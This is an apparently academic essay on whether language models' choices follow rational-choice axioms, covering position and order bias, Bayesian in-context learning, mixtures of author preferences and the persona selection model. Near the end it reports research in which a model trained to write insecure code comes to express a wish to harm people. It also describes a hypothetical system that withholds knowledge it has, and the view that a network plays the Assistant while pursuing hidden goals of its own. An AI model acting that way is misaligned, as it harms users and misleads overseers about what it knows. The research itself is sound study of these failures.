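Restricting the answer to one token simplifies the measurement, because each option corresponds to one logit. When options have longer names, the sampler draws several tokens. Luce's rule still holds for each draw, but removing one option can change the odds between the others. Suppose a model begins its answer with "New" 60% of the time and otherwise writes "Paris". After "New", it writes "York" or "Delhi" with equal probability, so New York has a probability of 30% and Paris 40%. If the operator removes New Delhi by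 blocking "Delhi" after "New", New York's probability rises to 60%. The odds of New York over Paris go from 3 to 4 up to 3 to 2, although the prompt and the logits haven't changed.

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning becomes part of the prompt from which it chooses, so the logits at the final step vary from run to run. Buchanan and Foster had four of the smaller models reason before choosing. Reasoning made the choices follow the estimated utility more strictly, but it also increased the size of the position bias in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, which is equivalent to a rise from about 4 to 14 percentage points of expected return.

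## How the order of the prompt changes the choice

Theories of rational choice treat menus as sets, because a menu of two portfolios is the same menu whichever portfolio comes first. Similarly, three flips of the same coin are the same evidence in any order. But a language model reads a sequence, so the prompt has to present the options or the evidence in some order. The model's choice depends only on the set if it responds identically to every order, and nothing in the standard design of language models ensures this.

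### Where order enters the computation

The output of attention alone doesn't depend on word order, because reordering the terms of a weighted sum doesn't change the result. A network with only attention would give each word the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog."

Positional encoding, such as the position vectors in Vaswani and colleagues' design, prevents this. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. With either method, moving a portfolio within the prompt changes the attention scores for its description, which can change the logits of "A" and "B".

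The mask is a separate source of order effects because it lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The vectors for the second portfolio can therefore reflect a comparison with the first, but the vectors for the first contain no information about the second. Swapping the portfolios reverses this, though in either order the tokens after both descriptions can draw on both in full.

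The order of the prompt can change the output even without positional encoding, because the causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions. Suppose the prompt is two coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and each layer replaces every number with the average of itself and any numbers before it. Heads then tails becomes 1 and 0.5 after the first layer, and 1 and 0.75 after the second. Tails then heads becomes 0 and 0.5, then 0 and 0.25. Without the mask, every number would be 0.5 in both cases.

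Order carries meaning in most training text, so a model that ignored it everywhere would have a higher loss. A model could still learn to ignore order where it is arbitrary, but the order of a list is often meaningful, since many writers put their strongest recommendation first. A model that has learned this may favour the first option even when the user listed the options at random.

### The order of evidence

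Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. One account holds that this is approximately Bayesian updating. The model starts with probabilities for the various processes that could have produced the examples, updates them on the examples, and predicts with the weighted average. If the examples are independent draws from one process, the result is the same in every order. The sequence is then exchangeable, meaning that for every length n and every reordering σ,

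$$P(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)=P(Y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Y_{\sigma(n)})$$

The converse is de Finetti's theorem, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies to transformers. A predictor that treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable behaves as if it were updating beliefs about an unknown distribution from which each observation is drawn independently.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first flip. After h heads in n flips, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads and one tail, it is 3/5, regardless of which flip came up tails.

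This predictor also has the *martingale property*: today's prediction equals the expected value of tomorrow's. The next flip is heads with probability 0.6, which would raise the prediction to 4/6, and tails with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 3/6. The average is

$$0.6\times\tfrac46+0.4\times\tfrac36=0.6$$

If the average were 0.65, the predictor would expect to become more confident in heads before seeing any new evidence.

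Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but so do some predictors that depend on the order of results. Suppose a predictor starts with a 50% probability of heads and moves a fifth of the way towards each new result. If its current prediction is p, the expected value of its next prediction is 0.8p + 0.2p, which equals p. But it predicts 48% after heads then tails, and 52% after tails then heads. So violating the martingale property proves that a predictor isn't exchangeable, but a predictor that has the property may still depend on order.

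Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They showed a model 20, 50 or 100 coin flips and had it continue the sequence 200 times. One check compared the two halves of each continuation, which should contain the same share of heads on average.

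After 50 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor if they continued for only 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. The models drifted more often when they continued for 100 flips. In a test with numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, even in continuations half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

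Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also noted that small errors accumulate. If each generated flip had a 1% chance of sending the sequence off course, this would happen in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100. The test is less informative about reordering evidence, because they shuffled the observed flips before each continuation and measured drift in what the models generated afterwards.

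Drift doesn't expose a model to a Dutch book on the flips either, because the chain rule still gives it one coherent distribution over sequences. The model's error is that this distribution doesn't describe repeated tosses of one coin, even though the prompt specified independent draws from the same distribution.

Later coin experiments had more mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models updated in a roughly Bayesian way in simple cases, and suggested that errors in harder cases may come more from poor starting probabilities than from faulty updating. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked models over 100 flips and found that their predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too close to 0% or 100%.

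### What order sensitivity costs a predictor

A model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the violation by the loss it adds. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q^g the model's prediction when the evidence comes in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

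$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)}_{\text{excess loss with one order}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{excess loss after averaging}}+J,\qquad J=\mathbb E_{Y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(Y)-\mathbb E_g\log q^g(Y)\big]\ge 0$$

The left side is the average loss, in excess of the Bayesian's, of a model given the evidence in one randomly chosen order. J is the part of this excess that comes from using a single order. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. J is zero when the order doesn't affect the prediction.

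Suppose a model has seen two heads and one tail, and predicts heads with probability 50% if the tail came last, 60% if it came second and 70% if it came first. The average of these predictions is 60%, which equals the Bayesian prediction, so the first term on the right is zero. J is 0.021 bits, which is small compared with the 0.97 bits of unavoidable uncertainty about the next flip.

Chlon and colleagues measured the total excess for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, after 256 examples. For binary sequences, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction in the 7B version and 0.011 bits in the 14B version. For sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 bits in the 7B version and 0.022 bits in the 14B version. These figures are for the model's probabilities mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, which prevents an enormous loss when the model assigns almost no probability to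 a symbol that then occurs.

With fewer examples, they could also compare the models with a non-Bayesian alternative, which predicts each symbol at its observed frequency. The two methods differ most on short sequences, because a Bayesian gives a positive probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, while the alternative gives it zero. After four examples of a four-symbol sequence, the models' order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones. After 256, the two methods make nearly the same predictions, so the low excess at that length is not evidence for either.

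Their results also indicate that most of the sensitivity comes from the position encoding. Without changing the 7B model's parameters, they restarted the position numbers at each example, so the encoding no longer showed which example came first. The variance of the predictions across orders fell by a factor of 21, while the loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. The mask was still in place and could account for some of the remaining variance.

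They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. The variance across orders was zero to within rounding error without an encoding, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with one. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the failure of exchangeability, but that goes too far for language models. Without an encoding, these small networks ignored order by design, so the experiment could not have shown an effect of the mask.

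### Why a small loss can still change a decision

The loss depends on how far a prediction is from the right one, but a decision can depend on whether the prediction is above or below a threshold. In the example with three flips, the Bayesian probability of heads is 60%, so someone offered a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 55 cents should buy it. The model would buy it in two of the three orders but not in the third.

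When a decision is closer, the order of the prompt can change the model's choice while barely increasing its loss. Suppose the right probability for answer A is 50%, and the model assigns it 51% in one order and 49% in the other. The excess loss is less than 0.0003 bits, but at a temperature near zero the answer changes every time the order does.

Chlon and colleagues derive a limit on how much predictions can vary between orders. The average squared difference between the predictions for two random orders is at most twice the average excess loss, measured in nats. An excess of 0.020 bits therefore allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of up to 17 percentage points, and 0.011 bits allows up to 12. The actual differences may be much smaller, but a low loss alone doesn't rule out differences this large.

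How often reordering a prompt changes a model's choice depends on how often its top options are nearly tied. When Chlon and colleagues reordered eight worked examples placed before exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probability a 7B model gave the correct answer varied across orders with an average standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Of the 359 questions the model got wrong after averaging over 16 orders, it got 319 wrong in every order.

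*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, changing the order of the answer options. Answers changed mainly where the top two options had similar probabilities. When the answer to only one of two questions changed, that question typically had the smaller gap between its top two probabilities about 85% of the time. Near ties are common in choices that depend on preference. Buchanan and Foster's models were also most likely to choose by position when two portfolios were about equally good.

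### The order of the options

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how the correct answer's position affects a model's accuracy on MMLU, where every question has four options. They put the correct answer in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and compared the model's accuracy across the four positions. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, when the model answered without reasoning first.

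| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Position bias doesn't follow model size closely. Li and colleagues say that larger models have much less of it, and the smallest model is clearly the worst, but Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B in both columns of the table. Adding the same five examples to the prompt widened the gap for some models and narrowed it for others. Language can matter even more. In a version of the test where models reasoned before answering, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

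A gap in average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. A common bias score is the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter. Ok and colleagues prove that when every option appears equally often in every position, this score equals the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's choice changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters.

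For example, a model that flips on 10% of four-option questions, and always answers A on those, has a score of 0.043. A model that flips on 40% makes much less stable choices, but it has the same score if it answers A on 44% of those questions and divides the rest equally among the other letters.

For the same reason, low average bias is weak evidence of stable preferences. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to dilemmas with no right answer, and a response's position had a negligible effect on how often it was chosen. But that result pools all the models, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out. It also doesn't measure how often a model changed its choice on a given dilemma.

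In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in every order they tried. They tested Jev, which has little overall position bias, and nine similar decision models. On hard exam questions, all ten lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this standard.

The losses grew with the length of the list. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when sorting customer requests into 4 categories, but only 44.2% with 151 categories. Part of this growth comes from the method, because Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options. If each order had an independent 1% chance of spoiling a correct answer, 4% of correct answers would be spoiled by at least one order when 4 were tried, and 78% when 151 were tried.

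### Averaging over orders

The obvious remedy is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities. With two options, this takes two calls and removes the effect of order completely, because the same two prompts are used whichever order the menu came in. With K options, removing it completely requires all K! orders, which means 24 calls for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

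Versions that need less computation use a sample of orders or the K rotations of the list, which put every option in every position once. These remove only part of the effect. *Rigel-Ladon* cites a test on two tasks with 20 options each, in which averaging over the rotations and correcting for favoured labels lowered the flip rate from 0.33 to 0.14 and 0.18. This method took 20 passes through the model per question.

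Liu and colleagues compared remedies on their own small decision model and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. The middle column below shows the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order.

| Method | Gap (points) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 10.4 | 67.9% |
| Average of 2 random orders | 7.0 | 68.3% |
| Average of 4 random orders | 5.0 | 68.5% |
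| Average of 8 random orders | 3.5 | 68.7% |
| Correction for favoured positions | 12.5 | 67.9% |
| Tree attention, added after training | 0.0 | 66.8% |
| Tree attention, used in training | 0.0 | 67.9% |

The correction estimates how much the model favours each position overall and divides this out. It widened the gap, which suggests that most of the sensitivity to order varies from question to question and is not a fixed preference for one position.

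Tree attention changes the network so that the order of the options no longer affects the choice through the mask or the position encoding. The tokens of each option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on the other options, and every option starts at the same position number. This takes a single pass but requires access to the network, so a user who only receives text from a hosted model has to reorder the options and ask again.

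With long lists, repeating the question for every rotation of the options takes much more time. In the test with 151 options, the small model typically took 0.04 seconds for one order and 4.8 seconds for all the rotations.

A model can also give the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse by multiplying each option's two probabilities. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of the new cases, the wrong answer had already been the model's most frequent choice. For a choice that depends on preference, the equivalent result is that the model consistently picks the option it picked most often before.

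Pairing an order with its reverse cancels a steady preference for earlier options over later ones, but it doesn't remove every position preference. If a model favours both ends of a list over the middle, the options at the ends keep their advantage when the list is reversed.

None of these methods makes choices consistent across different menus. Buchanan and Foster averaged over mirrored menus before they tested IIA, but adding a poor portfolio still changed the odds between the other two. Tree attention has the same limitation because Liu and colleagues' model still draws on the whole list in the final step, when it compares the options.

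Averaging is appropriate only if the order is arbitrary. A patient's temperature readings mean something different in reverse, and so does a conversation in which the user corrects an earlier statement. Chlon and colleagues tested a task in which the first example had a special role. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66, because the model could no longer distinguish the first example from the others.

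Even coin flips are exchangeable only if the coin stays the same. If someone may have swapped it partway through, the latest flips are better evidence about the next one, and a predictor should weight them more heavily. The person who writes the prompt may know whether the order is arbitrary, but the model has to infer this from the text.

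## Learning from many authors with different preferences

Language models learn from text written by a huge number of people, who want different things. Suppose these authors all have consistent preferences over three holidays, A, B and C, but belong to three equally large groups with different rankings.

| Ranking | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
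| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of all authors | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A model that predicts these authors exactly chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. At a temperature near zero, it makes these choices every time, so its preferences form a cycle that none of the authors has. At temperature 1, if a user asks the three questions in separate conversations, the answers form a cycle in either direction a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random answers.

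The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections and propose that the paradox explains much of the intransitivity in language models' choices.

A text predictor has a reason to learn what kinds of authors there are. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out, a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. The model's choice probabilities are then a weighted average,

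$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,P_k(A\mid x)$$

Here P_k is the probability that an author of type k picks A, and w_k(x) is the weight the model assigns to that type given the prompt x. *R²A* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for personas, the characters whose text a model can produce, and notes that the formula describes the model's behaviour without implying that the network computes the two factors separately.

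### What a fixed mixture cannot produce

The simplest case is a fixed mixture, in which every author has one stable ranking and the weights are the same for every prompt. This is the random preference model again, and softmax choice with fixed logits is a special case of it. A fixed mixture can produce the holiday cycle, but it cannot produce some other patterns.

The distribution of choices across authors obeys *regularity*, which means that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen. An author who picks A from a menu of A, B and C would also pick A from a menu of just A and B, so adding C can't increase the share of authors who pick A.

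Regularity is weaker than IIA. Suppose 40% of authors prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to A. If a near-copy of B is added to the menu and half of B's supporters prefer it, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The odds of A over B have doubled, which violates IIA, but neither original option's share has risen, so regularity holds.

So no option can lose more than the new one takes. In the earlier example with logits, A lost 16 percentage points when a poor option that took only 4% of the picks was added, so no fixed mixture of rankings could produce those figures. The tests of Jev with unrelated labels suggest that this also happens in practice. Those labels took at most 0.1% of the probability but shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, which is about 5 percentage points near even odds. Regularity would allow a log-odds shift this large only if one label already had more than about 99% of the probability.

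A fixed mixture also obeys the *triangle inequality*. A ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would be a cycle. Averaging over all the authors gives

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2$$

The three groups in the holiday example reach this limit exactly. If a model made each of the three choices 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings could explain its choices. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) notes that for up to five options, pairwise choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy this inequality for every three options. With more than five options, the probabilities must also meet other conditions.

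If every author also maximises expected utility, the mixture cannot violate the independence axiom in choices between two lotteries. Consider a choice between $50 for certain and an 80% chance of $70, and another between a 25% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $70. With the utility of winning nothing set at zero, an author takes the certain $50 if

$$u(50)>0.8\,u(70)$$

Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for taking the 25% chance of $50 in the other choice. Each author therefore picks the same prize both times, so the share of authors picking each prize stays the same. Economists call switching from the certain sum to the larger prize when both chances shrink in proportion the common-ratio effect. If an exact predictor picked the $50 with 70% probability in one choice and 40% in the other, and the weights stayed fixed, at least 30% of the authors must have switched. The economists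 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the general conditions under which choice probabilities can come from a mixture of expected utility maximisers in *Random Expected Utility* (2006).

Lowering the temperature can break some of these limits. In the holiday example, halving the temperature raises each probability from 2/3 to 4/5, so the sum around the cycle rises from 2 to 2.4. Regularity can also fail. In the near-copy example, a model at a temperature near zero picks B when the options are A and B. Adding the copy splits B's supporters and leaves A with the largest share, so the model then picks A. Temperature can't create a common-ratio effect, though, because two equal probabilities stay equal when the temperature changes.

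If an accurate predictor breaks one of these limits at temperature 1, either some authors are inconsistent or the weights change with the prompt. People often violate the independence axiom, so inconsistent authors could explain a common-ratio effect. They are a less certain explanation for violations of transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals is lacking, even in the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments.

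Changing the weights given to different authors can produce a common-ratio effect even if every author is consistent. Suppose half of the authors are cautious and always choose the $50, while the others always choose the $70. If an offer of $50 for certain reads like personal finance advice, the model may give the cautious authors a weight of 70%. If a choice between two small chances of winning reads more like a betting forum, it may give them only 40%. The model then favours the $50 in the first choice and the $70 in the second.

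The mixture explanation can fit almost anything. If some authors prefer each option in a pair, adjusting the authors' weights can reproduce any choice probability for that pair. The explanation is therefore testable only if the weights are fixed, or if someone can predict how the prompt will change them.

### Fitting several rankings to one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings describe a model's choices better than a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight, post-trained models every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about the decisions of self-driving cars. The prompts used four wordings, both orders of the options, and randomly chosen letters as labels.

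One noisy ranking could not explain the answers. If an agent has a single score for each item and adds independent noise of the same kind to every score, its choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues call such agents "random utility models", although the term usually also covers mixtures of rankings. They measured how far the models' answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and did the same for answers simulated from one noisy ranking. The models' answers fell further short for every model and task, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

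They then fitted a mixture. For each comparison, the fitted model draws ranking k with probability π_k. It either tosses a coin, with probability α_k, or chooses according to the difference between the two items' scores, θ_ik and θ_jk:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

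| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

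The estimates with an asterisk are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge well. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 19 clearly have more than one ranking.

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra rankings did more than fit noise by repeatedly hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. The mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

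The human answers to the moral dilemmas were also a mixture. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, favored saving doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Training seems to have narrowed the mixture to its most common view, but the same model had about three rankings for jokes.

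There are reasons to doubt that the fitted rankings correspond to groups of authors. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, two of the rankings put Denver third, almost level with New York, and the most heavily weighted one put it 41st. A large group of authors is unlikely to believe that Denver is nearly as big as New York. Chawla and colleagues describe such cases as structured confusion about particular items, and compare the rankings to different value systems only for moral and aesthetic choices. But the fitting procedure is the same for both kinds of task, so several fitted rankings are not in themselves evidence of several value systems.

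The number of rankings also doesn't match the amount of inconsistency it should explain. OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives had an average excess shortfall of 0.077 in probability, one of the largest in the study, but the mixture had only one ranking. GPT-OSS-20B had a much smaller excess on the same task, 0.019, but two rankings. One noisy ranking cannot produce any excess, so the mixture doesn't explain OLMo's inconsistency.

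The mixture was also fitted to answers from all the wordings and both orders together. Half of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian, so a fitted ranking could reflect a change in the prompt. Estimates close to five need particular caution because the procedure allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate in simulations with five. The procedure also treats every comparison as a new draw, so it cannot show whether a model keeps to one ranking during a conversation.

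### Testing whether any mixture fits

A mixture of rankings can do better than a single ranking and still be incorrect. Song and colleagues tested directly whether models' choices were compatible with any mixture of rankings. They used ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, half of them pretrained only and half chat versions. Each model chose between pairs of gambles from earlier experiments with people. In a typical pair, one gamble had a slightly higher prize and the other a slightly higher chance of winning. The gambles came in five sets of five. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, with six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities and ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 choices in all.

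For each model, set and format, two theories, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, were each compared with an unrestricted alternative. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the pretrained models had more consistent preferences, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing. A model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which satisfies both theories even though the model ignored the gambles. Probabilities near 50% also favour the mixture over weak stochastic transitivity, because they are at the centre of the range a mixture allows, but small changes in them can reverse majorities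 and create a cycle. This may be why the mixture fitted the pretrained models best. A chat version with stronger preferences has more opportunities to violate either theory.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided pooling. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without written reasoning. Each prompt described violations of two moral principles and asked which was worse. The violations included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty). The study covered seven principles and six levels of severity, and presented the violations in both orders.

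This gave 60 sets of choices, each with 21 probabilities, one per pair of principles. Wasson and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the first token of the answer. To test for a mixture, they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and checked whether any weights on them reproduced the 21 probabilities.

| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| Majority choices fit one ranking (weak stochastic transitivity) | 36 of 60 |
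| Every choice follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some fixed mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the sets had weak or unstable rankings. The result for majority choices is still far better than chance, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking. None of the sets from Gemini or Llama 4 fitted a mixture.

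A model can fail the mixture test without being seriously inconsistent. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time. It follows one ranking almost perfectly, but the sum around the cycle is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.03 = 2.01, just above the limit of 2, so no mixture fits. The counts alone don't show how many of the failures were this small.

The order of the two situations mattered more. Reversing it changed the ranking, or which principles formed cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set of Grok's choices, physical harm was the worst violation in the original order and the second least serious in the reversed order. Position bias, unlike stable moral preferences, can explain this.

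Averaging hid most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both one ranking and a mixture, and the four rankings were nearly the same. The four included Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture on any single set. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging preserves a fit that every set has, and it can also create one that no set has. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Llama results, which combine both orders, and about the rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to pooled answers.

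### From many authors to one character

A prompt changes the mixture because it is evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each type of author after a prompt is proportional to its original weight times the probability that this type would write the prompt. In the holiday example, a text in which someone picks A over B cannot come from an author who ranks the holidays B, C, A. If the same person then picks B over C, only authors with the ranking A, B, C remain. The model must then predict A over C, so its choices cannot complete a cycle within a single conversation, although they do across separate ones.

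Post-training may narrow the mixture more permanently. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and most of the behaviour users see follows from its traits.

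Some of the evidence comes from unexpected side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code when users ask for ordinary code may start to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happens because training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write such code, and someone who secretly adds security flaws is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the side effect does not appear.

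*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more direct test. Training a model only on third-person stories about human characters transferred some of the characters' traits to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant.

Other evidence comes from inside the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that directions in its internal vectors corresponding to traits such as being evil appeared early in pretraining and stayed stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that pretrained models encode emotions in text just as well as their post-trained versions do. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be one-sided, because current methods may be better at interpreting what a model learned in pretraining than what it learned later.

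Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself, which few human writers would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character who knows arithmetic well but habitually answers no to simple arithmetic questions. They also treat several other odd mistakes as poor portrayals of the Assistant. This explanation is plausible, but if any answer that is unlike a human's can count as a poor portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

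Post-training can also make a model more responsive to other characters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much 57 personal attributes in a prompt affected models' answers on three tasks. Depending on the model and the stage of training, the average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the pretrained model. In OLMo 3, training on example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks. A post-trained model can therefore have one default character and still be easier to turn into another. In terms of the formula, its weights may be more concentrated for an ordinary prompt but change more when the prompt describes someone.

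Even a single character could have inconsistent preferences. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the risk that the result is a patchwork. For example, an Assistant might take its attitude to financial risk from cautious advisers and its attitude to physical risk from mountaineers. Its preferences could be consistent for each kind of risk but still form cycles when a choice involves both.

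### The network or the character

The expected utility axioms could apply to the network or to the character it produces, and these two readings predict different behavior. If the network only predicts the text of many authors, there is little reason to expect it to satisfy the axioms. Its choices should change when the prompt suggests a different writer and become more consistent when the prompt describes one writer in detail, and the network should show no preferences of its own in other kinds of text.

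If the axioms apply to the Assistant, the same preferences should appear in all of its answers, whatever the wording or the order of the options. The moral choices don't fit this well, because they depend on which situation comes first, and a character who cares about harm has no reason to care about that. A defender of the persona selection model could say that the language model portrayed the Assistant poorly in these cases, but people who rely on the answers still get inconsistent advice. If the Assistant resembles the people in the training data, even a perfect portrayal should violate the independence axiom, as those people often do. The common-ratio effect would then be a sign of an accurate portrayal.

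Marks and colleagues also discuss views on which the network does more than portray a character. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. On the "operating system" view, the network has no goals, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters it simulates. On the intermediate "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects which character answers.

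A router that switches between characters can make a system inconsistent even if every character is consistent. In one of their examples, a pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training then rewards the model for being knowledgeable but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It can do this by answering as Bob when the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Neither character lies, but the system's answers leave out information the model has learned. If Alice and Bob also had different preferences, switching between them could produce a cycle in the system's preferences.

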